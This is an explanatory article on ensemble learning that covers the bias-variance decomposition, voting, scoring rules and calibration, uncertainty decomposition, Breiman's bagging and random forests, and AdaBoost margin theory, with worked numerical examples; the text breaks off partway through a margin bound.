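# Deep ensembles, bagging and test-time augmentation: the record before language models and what carries over to them

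## What an ensemble is and how its reliability is measured

An ensemble is a predictor that combines the outputs of several other predictors, called its members, by averaging them, taking a vote, or applying learned weights. People build ensembles because the combined prediction is often more accurate than a typical member's, and because the spread of the members' answers gives some indication of how far to trust it. Researchers developed the main methods for decision trees and neural networks from about 1990 on. People who use language models now apply the same idea when they draw several answers to one question and keep the most common one.

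### Where prediction error comes from

The usual setting is supervised learning, whose standard form Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) describe in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. The training data are pairs of an input (a photograph, the description of a flat) and its outcome (the word "cat", the sale price). A learner is a procedure that takes the training data and returns a predictor, which maps new inputs to outcomes. A loss function measures how wrong a prediction is, and the learner looks for a predictor with a low average loss on the training data. The user wants a low loss on inputs that are not in the training data. These two losses can differ considerably, because the training data are a finite sample and another sample would have produced a different predictor.

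For squared error, statisticians split the expected loss on a new input into three parts. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, take the split from work by Geman and colleagues in 1992:

expected squared error = noise + bias + variance

Two flats with identical descriptions can sell for different prices, so even the best possible prediction, the average price for that description, has some error, called noise. If we train the same learner on many different samples of past sales and average its predictions for one flat, the squared gap between that average and the best possible prediction is the bias. A learner that can only fit straight lines has a large bias wherever the true relation curves, and more sales data will not fix this. The variance is the scatter of the individual predictions around their average. Different training samples cause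 some of this scatter, but so does any other randomness in training, such as the random starting weights of a neural network.

### What averaging does to each part

Averaging does not change the noise, which no predictor can affect. It also does not change the bias if all members come from the same learner, because their average has the same expected value as each member's prediction. Different kinds of learner can err in different directions, in which case averaging cancels part of the bias. Wood and colleagues show that for squared error the ensemble's bias equals the members' average bias minus a term that measures how far apart their expected predictions are.

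That leaves the variance. Suppose M members each have variance s², and the correlation between any two of them is r, so that each pair has covariance r·s². The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances, here M of the one and M(M−1) of the other. Dividing the sum by M to get an average divides its variance by M²:

variance of the average = [M·s² + M(M−1)·r·s²] / M² = r·s² + (1−r)·s²/M

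With five members and s² = 1, the average has variance 0.2 if the members are uncorrelated and 0.68 if r is 0.6. Adding members shrinks only the right-hand term. At r = 0.6, even an infinite ensemble has variance 0.6, so adding members beyond the fifth can reduce the variance by at most 0.08.

r describes how the members' predictions for one input would vary together if someone repeated the whole training process with fresh data. Chance features of a training set affect all five networks trained on it, and r·s² measures this shared part of the variation. Much of designing an ensemble involves lowering r without making the members much worse, for instance by giving each member its own bootstrap sample (a random redraw of the training data) or by starting each network from different random weights.

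### Disagreement as a measurable quantity

The variance formula concerns an imagined population of training runs. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, found a companion result for the members one actually has, at a single input. Call the members' predictions q₁ to q_M, their average q̄ and the true value y. Each member's error splits into its distance from the average and the average's distance from the truth:

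(qᵢ − y)² = (qᵢ − q̄)² + 2(qᵢ − q̄)(q̄ − y) + (q̄ − y)²

Average this over the members. The middle term vanishes, since deviations from a mean sum to zero, and rearranging what remains gives the ambiguity decomposition:

(q̄ − y)² = average of (qᵢ − y)² − average of (qᵢ − q̄)²

The ensemble's squared error is the average member's squared error minus the members' disagreement. If the truth is 10 and two members predict 8 and 13, their squared errors are 4 and 9, which average 6.5. Their disagreement is 6.25, so the ensemble, which predicts 10.5, has a squared error of only 0.25. Two members that predict 12 and 13 have the same average squared error, but their disagreement is 0.25, so the ensemble's squared error is 6.25.

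The result is exact and needs no assumption about independence, but it compares the ensemble only with its average member, which people tend to forget. If two members predict 10 and 13 and one of them is exactly right, the ensemble's squared error is 2.25 and the better member's is zero. Anyone who knew in advance which member to trust would do better to use it alone. Krogh and Vedelsby also worked with weighted averages and noted that the best weight for a poor or redundant member can be zero.

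Disagreement does not depend on the true outcome y, so it can be measured on inputs whose outcomes are unknown. Krogh and Vedelsby used this to choose training data. They trained five small networks to learn a square wave, starting from a single example and adding one at a time. Each new example was either picked at random or was the one, out of 800 random inputs, on which the networks disagreed most. Over 40 repetitions of each method, the ensembles that chose examples by disagreement ended with clearly lower error and less variation between runs. Large disagreement guarantees a large average error among the members, because the ensemble's error cannot be negative. But small disagreement does not guarantee a small error, since strongly biased networks can agree with one another far from any training example and all be wrong.

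More disagreement between members does not always make an ensemble better, because raising it usually changes the members' own errors as well. Wood and colleagues compared ensembles of small networks (20 hidden units) with ensembles of larger ones (100) on images of handwritten digits. The small networks disagreed much more, but their ensemble was worse because the larger networks were much better individually.

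### Voting

Many predictors return a label, with no number to average, and the natural way to combine them is a vote. Hansen and Salamon (1990), in *Neural Network Ensembles*, proposed combining similar networks to reduce the classification error that remains after one has tuned a single network as well as one can. The arithmetic behind the hope is a binomial sum. Let five voters answer a question with two possible answers, each right with probability 0.7 and each independent of the rest. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are:

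10·(0.7³)(0.3²) + 5·(0.7⁴)(0.3) + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 ≈ 0.84

If five voters are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority is right 84% of the time. With 25 such voters, the figure is 98%. When there are two possible answers and each voter is right less than half the time, voting lowers accuracy. At 40% each, a majority of five is right only 32% of the time, and a majority of 25 only 15%. With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are split. If all the voters make identical errors, the group is only as accurate as a single voter.

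A majority vote can do better or worse than it would if the voters' errors were independent. For example, three voters might each get six of ten questions right. If exactly two voters are right on each of nine questions, the majority scores nine. If all three are right on the same four questions and only one is right on each of the other six, the majority scores four, which is worse than any single voter. The voters disagree in both cases, but disagreement helps only when the correct voters outnumber the one who is wrong. In the second case, each disputed question gets just one correct vote, which is too few to win.

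For this reason voting has no counterpart to the ambiguity decomposition. Wood and colleagues prove that when the loss counts wrong labels, the gain from combining depends on the true labels, whatever the combining rule. So nobody can tell from the votes alone whether the disagreement among them is useful.

### Scoring probabilities

A classifier usually outputs a probability for each possible answer, and an ensemble can average these probabilities across its members. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the top answer is right. A correct answer given 51% probability raises accuracy as much as one given 99%, so judging the ensemble requires scores that take confidence into account.

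Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the true answer. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, summed over the possible answers, where the outcome is 1 for the true answer and 0 for the others. Lower is better for both. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) classes both as proper scoring rules, so nobody can improve their expected score by reporting a probability other than the true one.

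When an ensemble averages its members' probabilities, its log loss and Brier score on any input are at most the average of its members' scores, the same kind of guarantee as for averaging numbers. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) derives this from the fact that both scores are convex functions of the predicted probabilities. Suppose one member gives the true answer a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. Their log losses are 0.11 and 2.30, or 1.20 on average, while their average prediction of 0.5 has a log loss of 0.69. With two possible answers, their Brier scores are 0.02 and 1.62, or 0.82 on average, against 0.50 for the ensemble. For the Brier score, the gap (here 0.32) equals the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the answers, so the ambiguity decomposition still holds exactly. For log loss, the gap depends on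 which answer is true.

The averaging method slightly affects the result. Some practitioners average the networks' raw outputs before converting them to probabilities, which is equivalent to taking a normalised geometric mean of the probabilities. If two members assign probabilities of 0.70 and 0.97 to the same class in a two-class problem, this method gives about 0.90, while the plain average gives 0.835. Wood and colleagues show that the geometric mean makes the log-loss gap independent of the label, which simplifies the theory but does not make it the better combiner in practice.

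Neither score separates poor accuracy from poor calibration. A predictor is calibrated if events to which it assigns a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. Expected calibration error measures calibration directly. To compute it, one groups the predictions by confidence (the probability of the top answer) and averages the gap between each group's mean confidence and its accuracy, weighting by group size.

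A low calibration error offers limited reassurance. Suppose it rains in a town on 70 days out of 100. One forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain every day. Another gives 80% on every day that turns out wet and 20% on every day that turns out dry.

| Score | Always 70% | 80% on wet days, 20% on dry days |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 100% |
| Log loss | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Brier score | 0.42 | 0.08 |
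| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.20 |

If calibration error is the only measure, a forecaster who always predicts the long-run average for the climate gets the best score. Calibration error also depends on how one groups the predictions, as Gillis and Trappenberg point out, and errors within a group can cancel. Suppose a classifier gives 80% confidence on every animal photograph in a set with equal numbers of cats and dogs. If it is right on all the cats and 60% of the dogs, its calibration error is zero.

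Log loss and the Brier score also have weaknesses. Log loss has no upper limit. A predictor that gave the true answer a probability of 1% scores 4.6 and one that gave it 0.01% scores 9.2, so a handful of confident mistakes can dominate the average over a large test set. Log loss is also unaffected by how the predictor spread its probability over the wrong answers. The Brier score has an upper limit of 2. With two possible answers, those same two mistakes score 1.96 and 2.00, and so small a difference is a serious weakness where a very confident error would be a disaster.

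The guarantee for log loss and the Brier score does not extend to calibration error, which averaging can make worse. Suppose one member assigns 100% to the right answer on half of a set of yes-or-no questions and 50% on the rest. A second member does the same with the halves swapped. Each is perfectly calibrated. Their average assigns 75% to the right answer on every question, so it is always right but only 75% confident, which gives a calibration error of 0.25. Its log loss is still lower than the members', at 0.29 compared with 0.35. Averaging pulls confidence towards the middle wherever members disagree, which improves calibration if they are overconfident but worsens it otherwise.

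These scores measure reliability only on the data used to compute them. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, such as scans from a hospital with a different machine. Researchers imitate it with datasets such as ImageNet-C, which adds blur, fog and other damage at rising levels of severity to photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. For ImageNetV2, researchers collected new photographs by repeating ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could, and networks still do worse on them. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, good calibration on familiar data is a weak guide to behaviour after a shift. Rescaling a network's confidence on held-out examples can repair its calibration on similar data but leave it confidently wrong on shifted data.

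### Two kinds of uncertainty

A prediction of 50% can mean that the outcome is random or that the predictor lacks knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference with a coin and a word. A coin toss is uncertain because the process is random, and studying the coin further won't help. Whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail" may be just as uncertain to somebody who doesn't speak Swahili, but they can look it up in a dictionary. Uncertainty from randomness is called aleatoric, and uncertainty from lack of knowledge is called epistemic. The distinction may not matter if a predictor must answer at once, but it matters when one can decline to answer, ask a specialist or collect more data, because more information can reduce only epistemic uncertainty.

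An ensemble can sometimes show whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic, which a single prediction of (0.5, 0.5) cannot. If two members predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), their average is (0.5, 0.5), the same as if both had predicted (0.5, 0.5), but the members disagree only in the first case. The usual way to quantify this uses entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is and equals 1 bit for an even two-way split. The entropy of the average prediction counts as total uncertainty, the average of the members' entropies as aleatoric, and the difference, known as the mutual information, as epistemic.

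| Members' predictions | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 1 bit | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 1 bit | 1 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) | 1 bit | 0.97 | 0.03 |

Keeping only the average discards this information. The bottom row shows a weakness that critics of the measure have emphasised. The two members predict opposite answers, but because both predictions have low confidence, the measure counts almost all of the uncertainty as aleatoric.

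Instead of entropy, Abe and colleagues use one minus the sum of the squared probabilities. With that measure, the pair at 0.9 and 0.1 has a total uncertainty of 0.50, of which 0.18 is the members' own uncertainty and 0.32 is disagreement. That 0.32 is the same quantity as the Brier gap above. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) argue in *Subjective Risk Decomposition* that once a loss is chosen, the matching measures of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty follow from it by algebra. On their account, log loss gives the entropy terms and other losses give other terms, so the rival measures in the literature do not contradict each other.

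That clarifies the formulas, but researchers still disagree about what epistemic uncertainty means. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, describe a learner that has ruled out every possibility except two, that an event is certain or that it is impossible. Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement would call this learner's uncertainty maximal, while those who define it by the number of candidate models remaining would call it close to zero, since only two are left. Whether uncertainty is reducible also depends on the setting. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of two classes that overlap when only one feature is known but separate cleanly once a second is measured, so uncertainty that looked aleatoric turns out to be reducible.

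In practice the two estimates also tend to rise and fall together. Kirchhof and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues, in which aleatoric and epistemic estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods, including ensembles of networks on ImageNet. The aleatoric estimates were about as good at picking out unfamiliar images as the epistemic ones, which are meant for that task. A correlation is to be expected, because a model that has learned little about some kind of input has also learned little about how noisy its outcomes are. Still, it is a reason not to treat the epistemic estimate as a direct measurement of ignorance. Members of an ensemble can agree completely when the outcome is a true coin flip, but also when they have all missed the same information.

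## Bagging and random forests, 1994 to 2001

An ensemble needs members that differ, but many learners return the same predictor every time they run on the same data. In 1994 the statistician Leo Breiman proposed making the members differ by randomly resampling the training data for each one. Cutler (2010), in *Remembering Leo Breiman*, traces the idea to Breiman's interest in unstable learners, whose predictors change a lot when the training data change a little. By June 1994 he had found that he could stabilize such learners by altering the data slightly many times and averaging the results, but he did not yet know which alteration worked best. By September he had chosen one and named the method bagging, short for "bootstrap aggregating".

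His main example of an unstable learner was the decision tree, a method he had helped to develop. A tree sorts inputs into groups, called leaves, through a series of yes-or-no tests (is the patient over 60? is the blood pressure below 90?). It predicts the most common label, or the average outcome, among the training examples in the input's leaf. The learner builds the tree by picking, at each step, the test that best separates the training examples. When two tests do almost equally well, changing a few examples can reverse the choice, and every test further down may then change too.

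### The procedure

Bagging works as follows:

1. From a training set of N examples, draw N at random, putting each one back before drawing the next. The result is a bootstrap sample.
2. Train a predictor on that sample.
3. Repeat both steps, for example 50 times.
4. For a new input, average the predictions if they are numbers, or take a vote if they are labels.

A bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the examples and contains the other 63%, some of them several times. Each draw misses a given example with probability 1 − 1/N, so all N draws miss it with probability (1 − 1/N)ᴺ, which is 0.366 for N = 100 and approaches 1/e ≈ 0.368 as N grows. Breiman (1996), in *Bagging Predictors*, also tried samples twice as large, which leave out only about 14%, and found no gain in accuracy.

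### The ideal average and its imitation

For numerical predictions, Breiman imagines training a model on each of an unlimited supply of fresh training sets and averaging the models' predictions for a given input. The mean squared error of this ideal average is never higher than the average mean squared error of the individual models, and the difference equals the variance of their predictions. The algebra is the same as in Krogh and Vedelsby's decomposition, but with all possible training sets in place of the members of an actual ensemble.

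Bagging only approximates the average of predictors trained on fresh training sets, because it draws all its training sets from one data set. If that data set happens to contain too many expensive flats, so will most of the resamples. A stable learner gives nearly the same predictor on every fresh training set, so even the ideal average would barely improve on it. Using resampled sets instead then reduces accuracy somewhat, with no benefit in return. Breiman concluded that bagging must start to do harm at some crossover point between instability and stability.

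To see why, suppose a learner simply predicts the average price in a sample of flats, and this average has variance v over repeated samples. The average of a bootstrap sample has a variance of about 2v, half from the original draw and half from the resampling. Any two bootstrap averages share the original draw, so their correlation is about 0.5. By the variance formula from the previous section, adding members cannot reduce the variance below 0.5 × 2v = v, the variance of the plain average. With 50 bootstrap samples the variance is 1.02v, slightly worse than without bagging.

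Bagging helps decision trees because resampling changes their split points. A single tree might predict one price for flats below 70 square metres and a much higher one for flats above, even though the exact threshold depended on a few sales. Bagged trees split at different sizes, so averaging their predictions turns the abrupt step into a gradual slope.

### When a vote helps

For labels, Breiman compares two sets of probabilities at the same input. Suppose that among patients with a certain description 90% are healthy and 10% are ill. Suppose also that a learner trained on many different training sets predicts "healthy" 60% of the time and "ill" 40% of the time. Breiman calls such a learner order-correct at this input, because the label it predicts most often is also the most probable one. A single predictor is right with probability

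0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

A vote among predictors trained on many different training sets always comes out as "healthy" and is right 90% of the time, which is the best any predictor can do. If the learner favours the right label even slightly, the vote removes all the error except the noise.

The same mechanism makes a poor predictor worse. If the learner predicted "healthy" 40% of the time and "ill" 60%, a single predictor would be right with probability 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42. The vote would always be "ill" and would be right 10% of the time. Voting, unlike averaging numbers, carries no guarantee against this. If a learner favored the more likely label 60 to 40 on half of all inputs and the less likely label 60 to 40 on the other half, its overall accuracy would be 50% with or without voting.

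### The 1996 experiments

Breiman tested bagged trees on seven classification data sets, one simulated and six real. He held out a test set, which for the real data sets was a tenth of the data. He grew a tree on the rest and pruned it, removing branches that did not help on other data. He then grew and pruned 50 more trees on bootstrap samples and combined their predictions by vote. He repeated this for 100 random splits and published the averages.

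On waveform, a simulated problem with three classes and 300 training examples, the error fell from 29.1% for a single tree to 19.3% for the vote of the bagged trees. No predictor can get below 14% on this problem, so bagging removed about two thirds of the avoidable error. On a set of 768 medical records used to predict diabetes, error fell only from 25.3% to 23.9%. Breiman suspected that little avoidable error was left, because the best of 22 methods in an earlier comparison had reached 22.3%. On the other five data sets, bagging cut the error by between 21% and 43%.

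Breiman's 1994 technical report, *Bagging Predictors*, gave a much better diabetes result than the 1996 paper, with the error falling from 23.4% to 18.8%. For the report, he duplicated the record of every diabetic patient to balance the classes before splitting the data, so a copy of a test patient's record could end up in the training set. That probably explains much of the difference, although he also changed how he pruned the trees. The 1996 paper dropped the duplicates for diabetes but kept nine copies of each record of a death in the heart-attack data. The 43% reduction comes from that data, so I would not put much weight on it.

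Breiman also tested bagging on four larger data sets that came with fixed test sets. On images of distorted capital letters, bagging reduced the error from 12.6% to 6.4%. The largest relative reduction, 77%, was on data from the Space Shuttle, but that was a drop from about nine errors to two in 14,500 test cases. For regression, Breiman used 25 trees on five data sets and reduced the mean squared error by 21% to 46%.

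He also varied the number of bootstrap samples on the waveform dataset. The error was 21.8% with 10 samples, 19.4% with 25, and 19.3% with both 50 and 100. This is the pattern to expect from the variance formula, since extra members shrink only one of its two terms.

Two further experiments tested the claim about stability. In one, Breiman bagged a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the most similar training example. With 100 bootstrap samples, its error changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point on each of six data sets. The most similar example is in about 63% of the bootstrap samples, so its label almost always wins the vote.

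In the other experiment, Breiman simulated 60 cases with 30 variables and fitted linear regressions by forward selection, which repeatedly adds the variable that most improves the fit. Small changes in the data can alter which variables are selected, so the procedure is unstable when it uses few of them. A regression on all 30 involves no selection and is fairly stable. He averaged 50 bootstrap versions at every size from one variable to 30 and repeated the simulation 250 times. When 15 or 27 of the variables truly mattered, the best bagged regression was substantially better than the best ordinary one. When only three mattered, forward selection was already close to optimal and bagging did not improve it. In all three settings, bagging increased the error once the regression used more than a certain number of variables. A bootstrap sample of 60 cases contains only about 38 distinct ones,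 which is very few for estimating 30 coefficients.

Breiman counted neural networks among the unstable learners and expected bagging to help them too, but in later experiments deep networks performed worse when trained on bootstrap samples.

### Random features and out-of-bag error

Bagged trees still resemble each other. If one feature separates the classes much better than the rest, nearly every tree will test it first. Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, made the trees differ more by adding a second source of randomness. At each split, the learner draws a few features at random and picks the best test among those only. It grows each tree to full size on its own bootstrap sample, without pruning. Cutler reports that the usual default number of features to draw for classification became the square root of the total. Breiman tried drawing one feature and drawing about the base-2 logarithm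 of the total, and was surprised at how well one worked. The error rates of the two settings differed by less than one percentage point on average.

The 1996 and 2001 papers share seven data sets on which their results are roughly comparable. The 2001 paper used 100 trees instead of 50, and its random splits were different for most of the data sets.

| Error (%) | One pruned tree | Bagged trees | Average tree in the forest | Random forest |
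|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform | 29.1 | 19.3 | 34.0 | 17.2 |
| Glass | 30.4 | 23.6 | 36.9 | 20.6 |
| Ionosphere | 11.2 | 7.9 | 12.7 | 7.1 |
| Breast cancer | 5.9 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 2.9 |
| Diabetes | 25.3 | 23.9 | 33.1 | 24.2 |
| Letters | 12.6 | 6.4 | 19.8 | 3.5 |
| Satellite images | 14.8 | 10.3 | 17.2 | 8.6 |

The individual trees in the forest were less accurate than a single pruned tree on every data set, but the forest was more accurate than the bagged trees on all but one. The lower correlation between the trees more than made up for their lower accuracy.

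Bootstrap sampling also makes it possible to estimate a forest's error without a separate test set. Each training example is missing from about 37% of the samples, and the trees trained on those samples can vote on its label. The out-of-bag error is the share of training examples that these votes misclassify. According to Breiman, earlier experiments had shown it to be as accurate as a test set of the same size as the training set. It tends to be somewhat too high when the forest is small, because only about a third of the trees vote on each example. It measures error only on data of the same kind as the training set, so it can't detect distribution shift. Duplicate records also make it unreliable, since a tree trained without one copy may have been trained on another.

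### Strength and correlation

Breiman proved that the error of a forest approaches a limit as the number of trees grows, so adding trees does not cause overfitting. He then derived an upper bound on that limit. The derivation uses the margin of an example, which is the share of trees that vote for the right label minus the largest share for any wrong one. The forest is wrong when the margin is negative. The strength s is the average margin over all examples. If s is positive, Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can fall far from its mean, gives

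error ≤ (variance of the margin) / s²

For a given example, a tree contributes +1 to the margin if it votes for the right label, −1 if it votes for the most popular wrong label, and 0 otherwise. The forest's margin is the average of these contributions. With very many trees only the correlated part of their variance survives, so the variance of the margin is at most r times the variance of a typical tree's contribution. That contribution lies between −1 and 1 and has mean s, so its variance is at most 1 − s². Together these give

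error ≤ r(1 − s²) / s²

This r measures how much the trees are right and wrong on the same examples. It differs from the r in the previous section, which was the correlation between predictions for a single input over repeated training.

Breiman estimated s and r on a simulated problem with ten classes and 1,000 yes-or-no features, each carrying very little information. With ten random features per split, s was 0.22 and r was 0.045. The bound is 0.045 × (1 − 0.048) / 0.048 ≈ 0.88, which guarantees only that the forest is wrong at most 88% of the time. The forest's actual test error was 3.0%, although its individual trees were wrong 65% of the time. With one random feature per split, the bound is 2.5, which places no constraint on an error rate, and the actual error was 10.7%.

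Breiman called the bound "likely to be loose". It is loose partly because the limit on the variance, 1 − s², is too high when many trees vote for neither of the two leading labels. Replacing that limit with the variance implied by his figures, about 0.43, lowers the bound from 88% to about 40%. The remaining looseness comes mainly from Chebyshev's inequality, which has to hold for margins of any distribution. If the margins followed a bell curve with the same mean and variance, about 6% of them would be negative.

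The bound is more useful as a guide to design, because it shows the trade-off between the strength of the trees and the correlation between them. On sonar recordings, Breiman varied the number of random features per split from 1 to 50. Beyond about four features, strength stopped rising while correlation kept growing, and the error was lowest at four to eight. On the larger set of satellite images, strength and correlation both kept rising slowly as features were added, and the error fell slightly.

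The corresponding bound for regression is much tighter. If the trees' predictions are right on average over all inputs, the forest's mean squared error is at most a single tree's error times the correlation between the trees' errors. On Boston house prices, a single tree had an error of 26.3 and the correlation was 0.45, so the bound was 11.8. The forest's out-of-bag error was 11.6.

### Forests as averages of interpolating trees

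Breiman doubted that reducing variance through averaging fully explained the accuracy of his random forests. They were about as accurate as AdaBoost, which trains trees one after another and can reduce bias as well as variance, so he thought forests must also reduce bias. He wrote that the mechanism for this "is not obvious".

*Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers* (Wyner, Olson and colleagues, 2015) argues that fitting the training data perfectly, which statisticians usually treat as a sign of overfitting, can protect a classifier from noise, provided that each wrong label affects only the predictions immediately around it. Random forests come close to a perfect fit. A fully grown tree reproduces every label in its bootstrap sample, and each example is in about 63% of the samples, so the forest's vote reproduces nearly every training label, including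 labels that are pure noise.

They tested this on a square with 400 evenly spread points, of which a random 80% had the label +1 and the rest −1. The labels had nothing to do with position, so the best rule was to predict +1 everywhere. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which also fits its training data perfectly, predicted +1 on 79% of the square, and a forest of 500 trees did so on 94%. In plots of individual trees, a −1 label typically produces a thin strip of −1 predictions, and the position of the strip varies from tree to tree. The forest's vote removes most of each strip and leaves a small spot around the −1 point.

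A pruned tree would have done perfectly on that square by making no splits. In another simulation, the more likely label inside a circle differed from the one outside it, and 10% of labels were noise. The forest's error was about 13%, compared with 20% for the nearest-neighbour classifier and 18% for a pruned tree, which was too simple to trace the circle.

I read this as adding to the variance account more than competing with it. Wyner and colleagues describe a fully grown tree as having low bias and high variance, and say that averaging reduces the variance. Their account suggests an answer to Breiman's puzzle. A single tree needs pruning, which adds bias, but the trees in a forest can stay unpruned because the vote reduces the variance. The forest then has less bias than the pruned tree, even though averaging itself does not reduce bias.

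Other evidence suggests that interpolation is neither necessary nor sufficient for an ensemble to improve on its members. Breiman's bagged trees of 1996 were pruned, and his regression forests of 2001 did not split groups of fewer than five examples, yet both improved clearly on single trees. The nearest-neighbour classifier does interpolate, but bagging did not improve it because its errors stay in the same places from one bootstrap sample to the next, and a vote helps only when members err in different places. In one simulation with five features, Wyner and colleagues split each ensemble into groups of trees and measured how strongly the groups' errors correlated. The correlation averaged 0.92 for bagged trees and, as Breiman's theory predicts, was lower for a random forest, at 0.81.

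Most of their evidence comes from simulations, where they know which labels are noise. They also reversed 100 of the training labels in a set of 5,404 recorded vowels. The forest's error rose from 9.4% to 10.0%, and the nearest-neighbour classifier's rose from 10.5% to 12.6%.

### Vote shares as probabilities

The share of trees that vote for a label can be far from the label's true probability, though people often read it as that probability. In Breiman's example of order-correctness, 60% of the trees vote "healthy" where the true probability is 90%, so the label is as good as it can be but the probability is far off. *Making Sense of Random Forest Probabilities* (2018) includes a simulation in which a forest reaches the lowest possible error rate with extremely poor probabilities. This can happen because, with 500 trees, 251 correct votes are enough to get the label right.

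In practice, vote shares are usually much better than that. A likely reason is that a forest works somewhat like a nearest-neighbour method with a flexible measure of distance, a 2006 result that Cutler credits to Lin and Jeon. A label's vote share is then roughly its share among similar training examples, which is a sensible estimate of its probability. Still, *Calibration of Machine Learning Classifiers for Probability of Default Modelling* (2017) found that some studies described forests as well calibrated while others reported room for improvement.

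Shaker and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Random Forest Calibration*, ran a broader comparison on 30 real two-class data sets. A forest of 100 trees with default settings had an average log loss of 0.34, compared with 1.08 for a single tuned decision tree, and its average Brier score was 22% lower. Forests were in or near the top group of learners on every measure, although a tuned version of boosting had a lower log loss.

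If all 100 trees vote for the wrong label, the true label gets a probability of zero, which log loss penalizes very heavily. On the smallest data set, with 130 examples, going from 100 trees to 500 reduced the log loss from 0.74 to 0.32, while the Brier score changed by less than 1%. The log loss probably fell because a few wrong votes were no longer unanimous.

Shaker and Hüllermeier also simulated classes that overlap heavily, with true probabilities close to 50%. With only two features, default forests gave probabilities that were much too extreme, and so did forests with five times as many trees. All the trees relied on the same few nearby labels, so their errors were correlated and averaging could not remove them. With more features, the trees varied more and the problem shrank. Limiting the depth of the trees also helped. In another simulation with two features, trees of depth 4 gave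 better probabilities than trees of depth 2 or 8, because shallow leaves mix inputs with different true probabilities and deep leaves hold too few examples for a reliable estimate. Fully grown trees may therefore work well for predicting labels but poorly for predicting probabilities.

Vote shares can also be corrected afterwards, by using held-out examples to learn which probability each share should correspond to. None of the methods that Shaker and Hüllermeier tested consistently improved on a forest with well-chosen settings. The method with the best calibration error reduced it from 0.077 to 0.064 on average, but its Brier score was 8% higher than the uncorrected tuned forest's.

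## Boosting, margins and mislabelled data, from 1995

Bagging reduces variance but not bias, so it does little for a learner that is too simple for its task. Boosting can also reduce bias, because it trains its members one after another, each concentrating on the examples that earlier members got wrong. The idea came from a theoretical question that Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant raised in the late 1980s: can a weak learner, whose predictors are right only slightly more often than a coin toss, be turned into one that is as accurate as one likes? Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced AdaBoost in 1995. According to *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets* (Larsen and Schalburg, 2025), it was the first efficient and practical way to do this.

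### One round of AdaBoost

With N training examples and two possible labels, AdaBoost works as follows:

1. Give every example the weight 1/N.
2. Train a member on the weighted examples.
3. Add up the weights of the examples that this member misclassifies. The sum is its weighted error ε.
4. Give the member the voting weight α = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε).
5. Multiply the weight of each misclassified example by exp(α) and the weight of every other example by exp(−α). Then rescale the weights so that they sum to 1.
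6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the chosen number of rounds, T.
7. For a new input, add up the voting weights behind each label and predict the label with the larger total.

Suppose there are ten examples with weight 0.1 each, and the first member gets three of them wrong. Its weighted error ε is 0.3, so its voting weight is ½ ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.42. Step 5 raises the weights of the three misclassified examples to 0.153 each and lowers the other seven to 0.065. After rescaling, the weights are 0.167 and 0.071, so the three misclassified examples carry half of the total, as they would for any ε. On the new weights, the member just trained is no better than a coin toss, so the learner has to produce a different one.

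Before rescaling, the weights in step 5 sum to 2√(ε(1 − ε)), which is 0.917 in this example. Freund and Schapire proved that the ensemble's error on the training data is at most the product of these sums over all rounds. If every member's weighted error is at most ½ − γ, the product is at most exp(−2γ²T), so the training error shrinks exponentially. With ε = 0.3 in every round, the product falls below 0.001 after 80 rounds. The ensemble would then classify every example in a training set of 1,000 correctly, because a single mistake would be an error of 0.001.

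In *Boosting the Margin* (1998), Schapire, Freund and colleagues compared how boosting and bagging affect bias and variance. On one simulated problem, a decision stump (a tree with a single test) had an error of 40.6%. Bagged stumps did no better, at 41.4%, but boosting cut the error to 12.2%. By Breiman's definitions for classification, boosting reduced the bias from 32.3 to 2.7 percentage points and raised the variance slightly, from 6.7 to 8.0. A weighted vote of many stumps can trace boundaries that no single stump can, and the reweighting steers the learner towards stumps that help form them.

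### Why test error kept falling

Schapire and colleagues boosted C4.5, a standard decision-tree learner, on images of capital letters. A single tree had a test error of 13.8%. After five rounds, the ensemble made no mistakes on the training data and had a test error of 8.4%. After 1,000 rounds, it contained more than two million tree nodes, and its test error was 3.1%, less than half that of 1,000 bagged trees (6.6%). The theory of the time included an overfitting term that grew with the number of rounds, so it predicted that test error would eventually rise.

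Their explanation uses the margin, now computed from the members' voting weights. Training error depends only on whether the margin is positive. AdaBoost's example weights also depend on its size, so later rounds keep raising small margins after training error reaches zero. In the letter experiment, the share of training examples with a margin below 0.5 fell from 7.7% at round 5 to zero by round 100.

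They then proved a bound for any weighted vote. Let K be the number of different predictors the learner could return, and choose any threshold θ between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set,

test error ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most θ) + C·√[(ln N · ln K / θ² + ln(1/δ)) / N]

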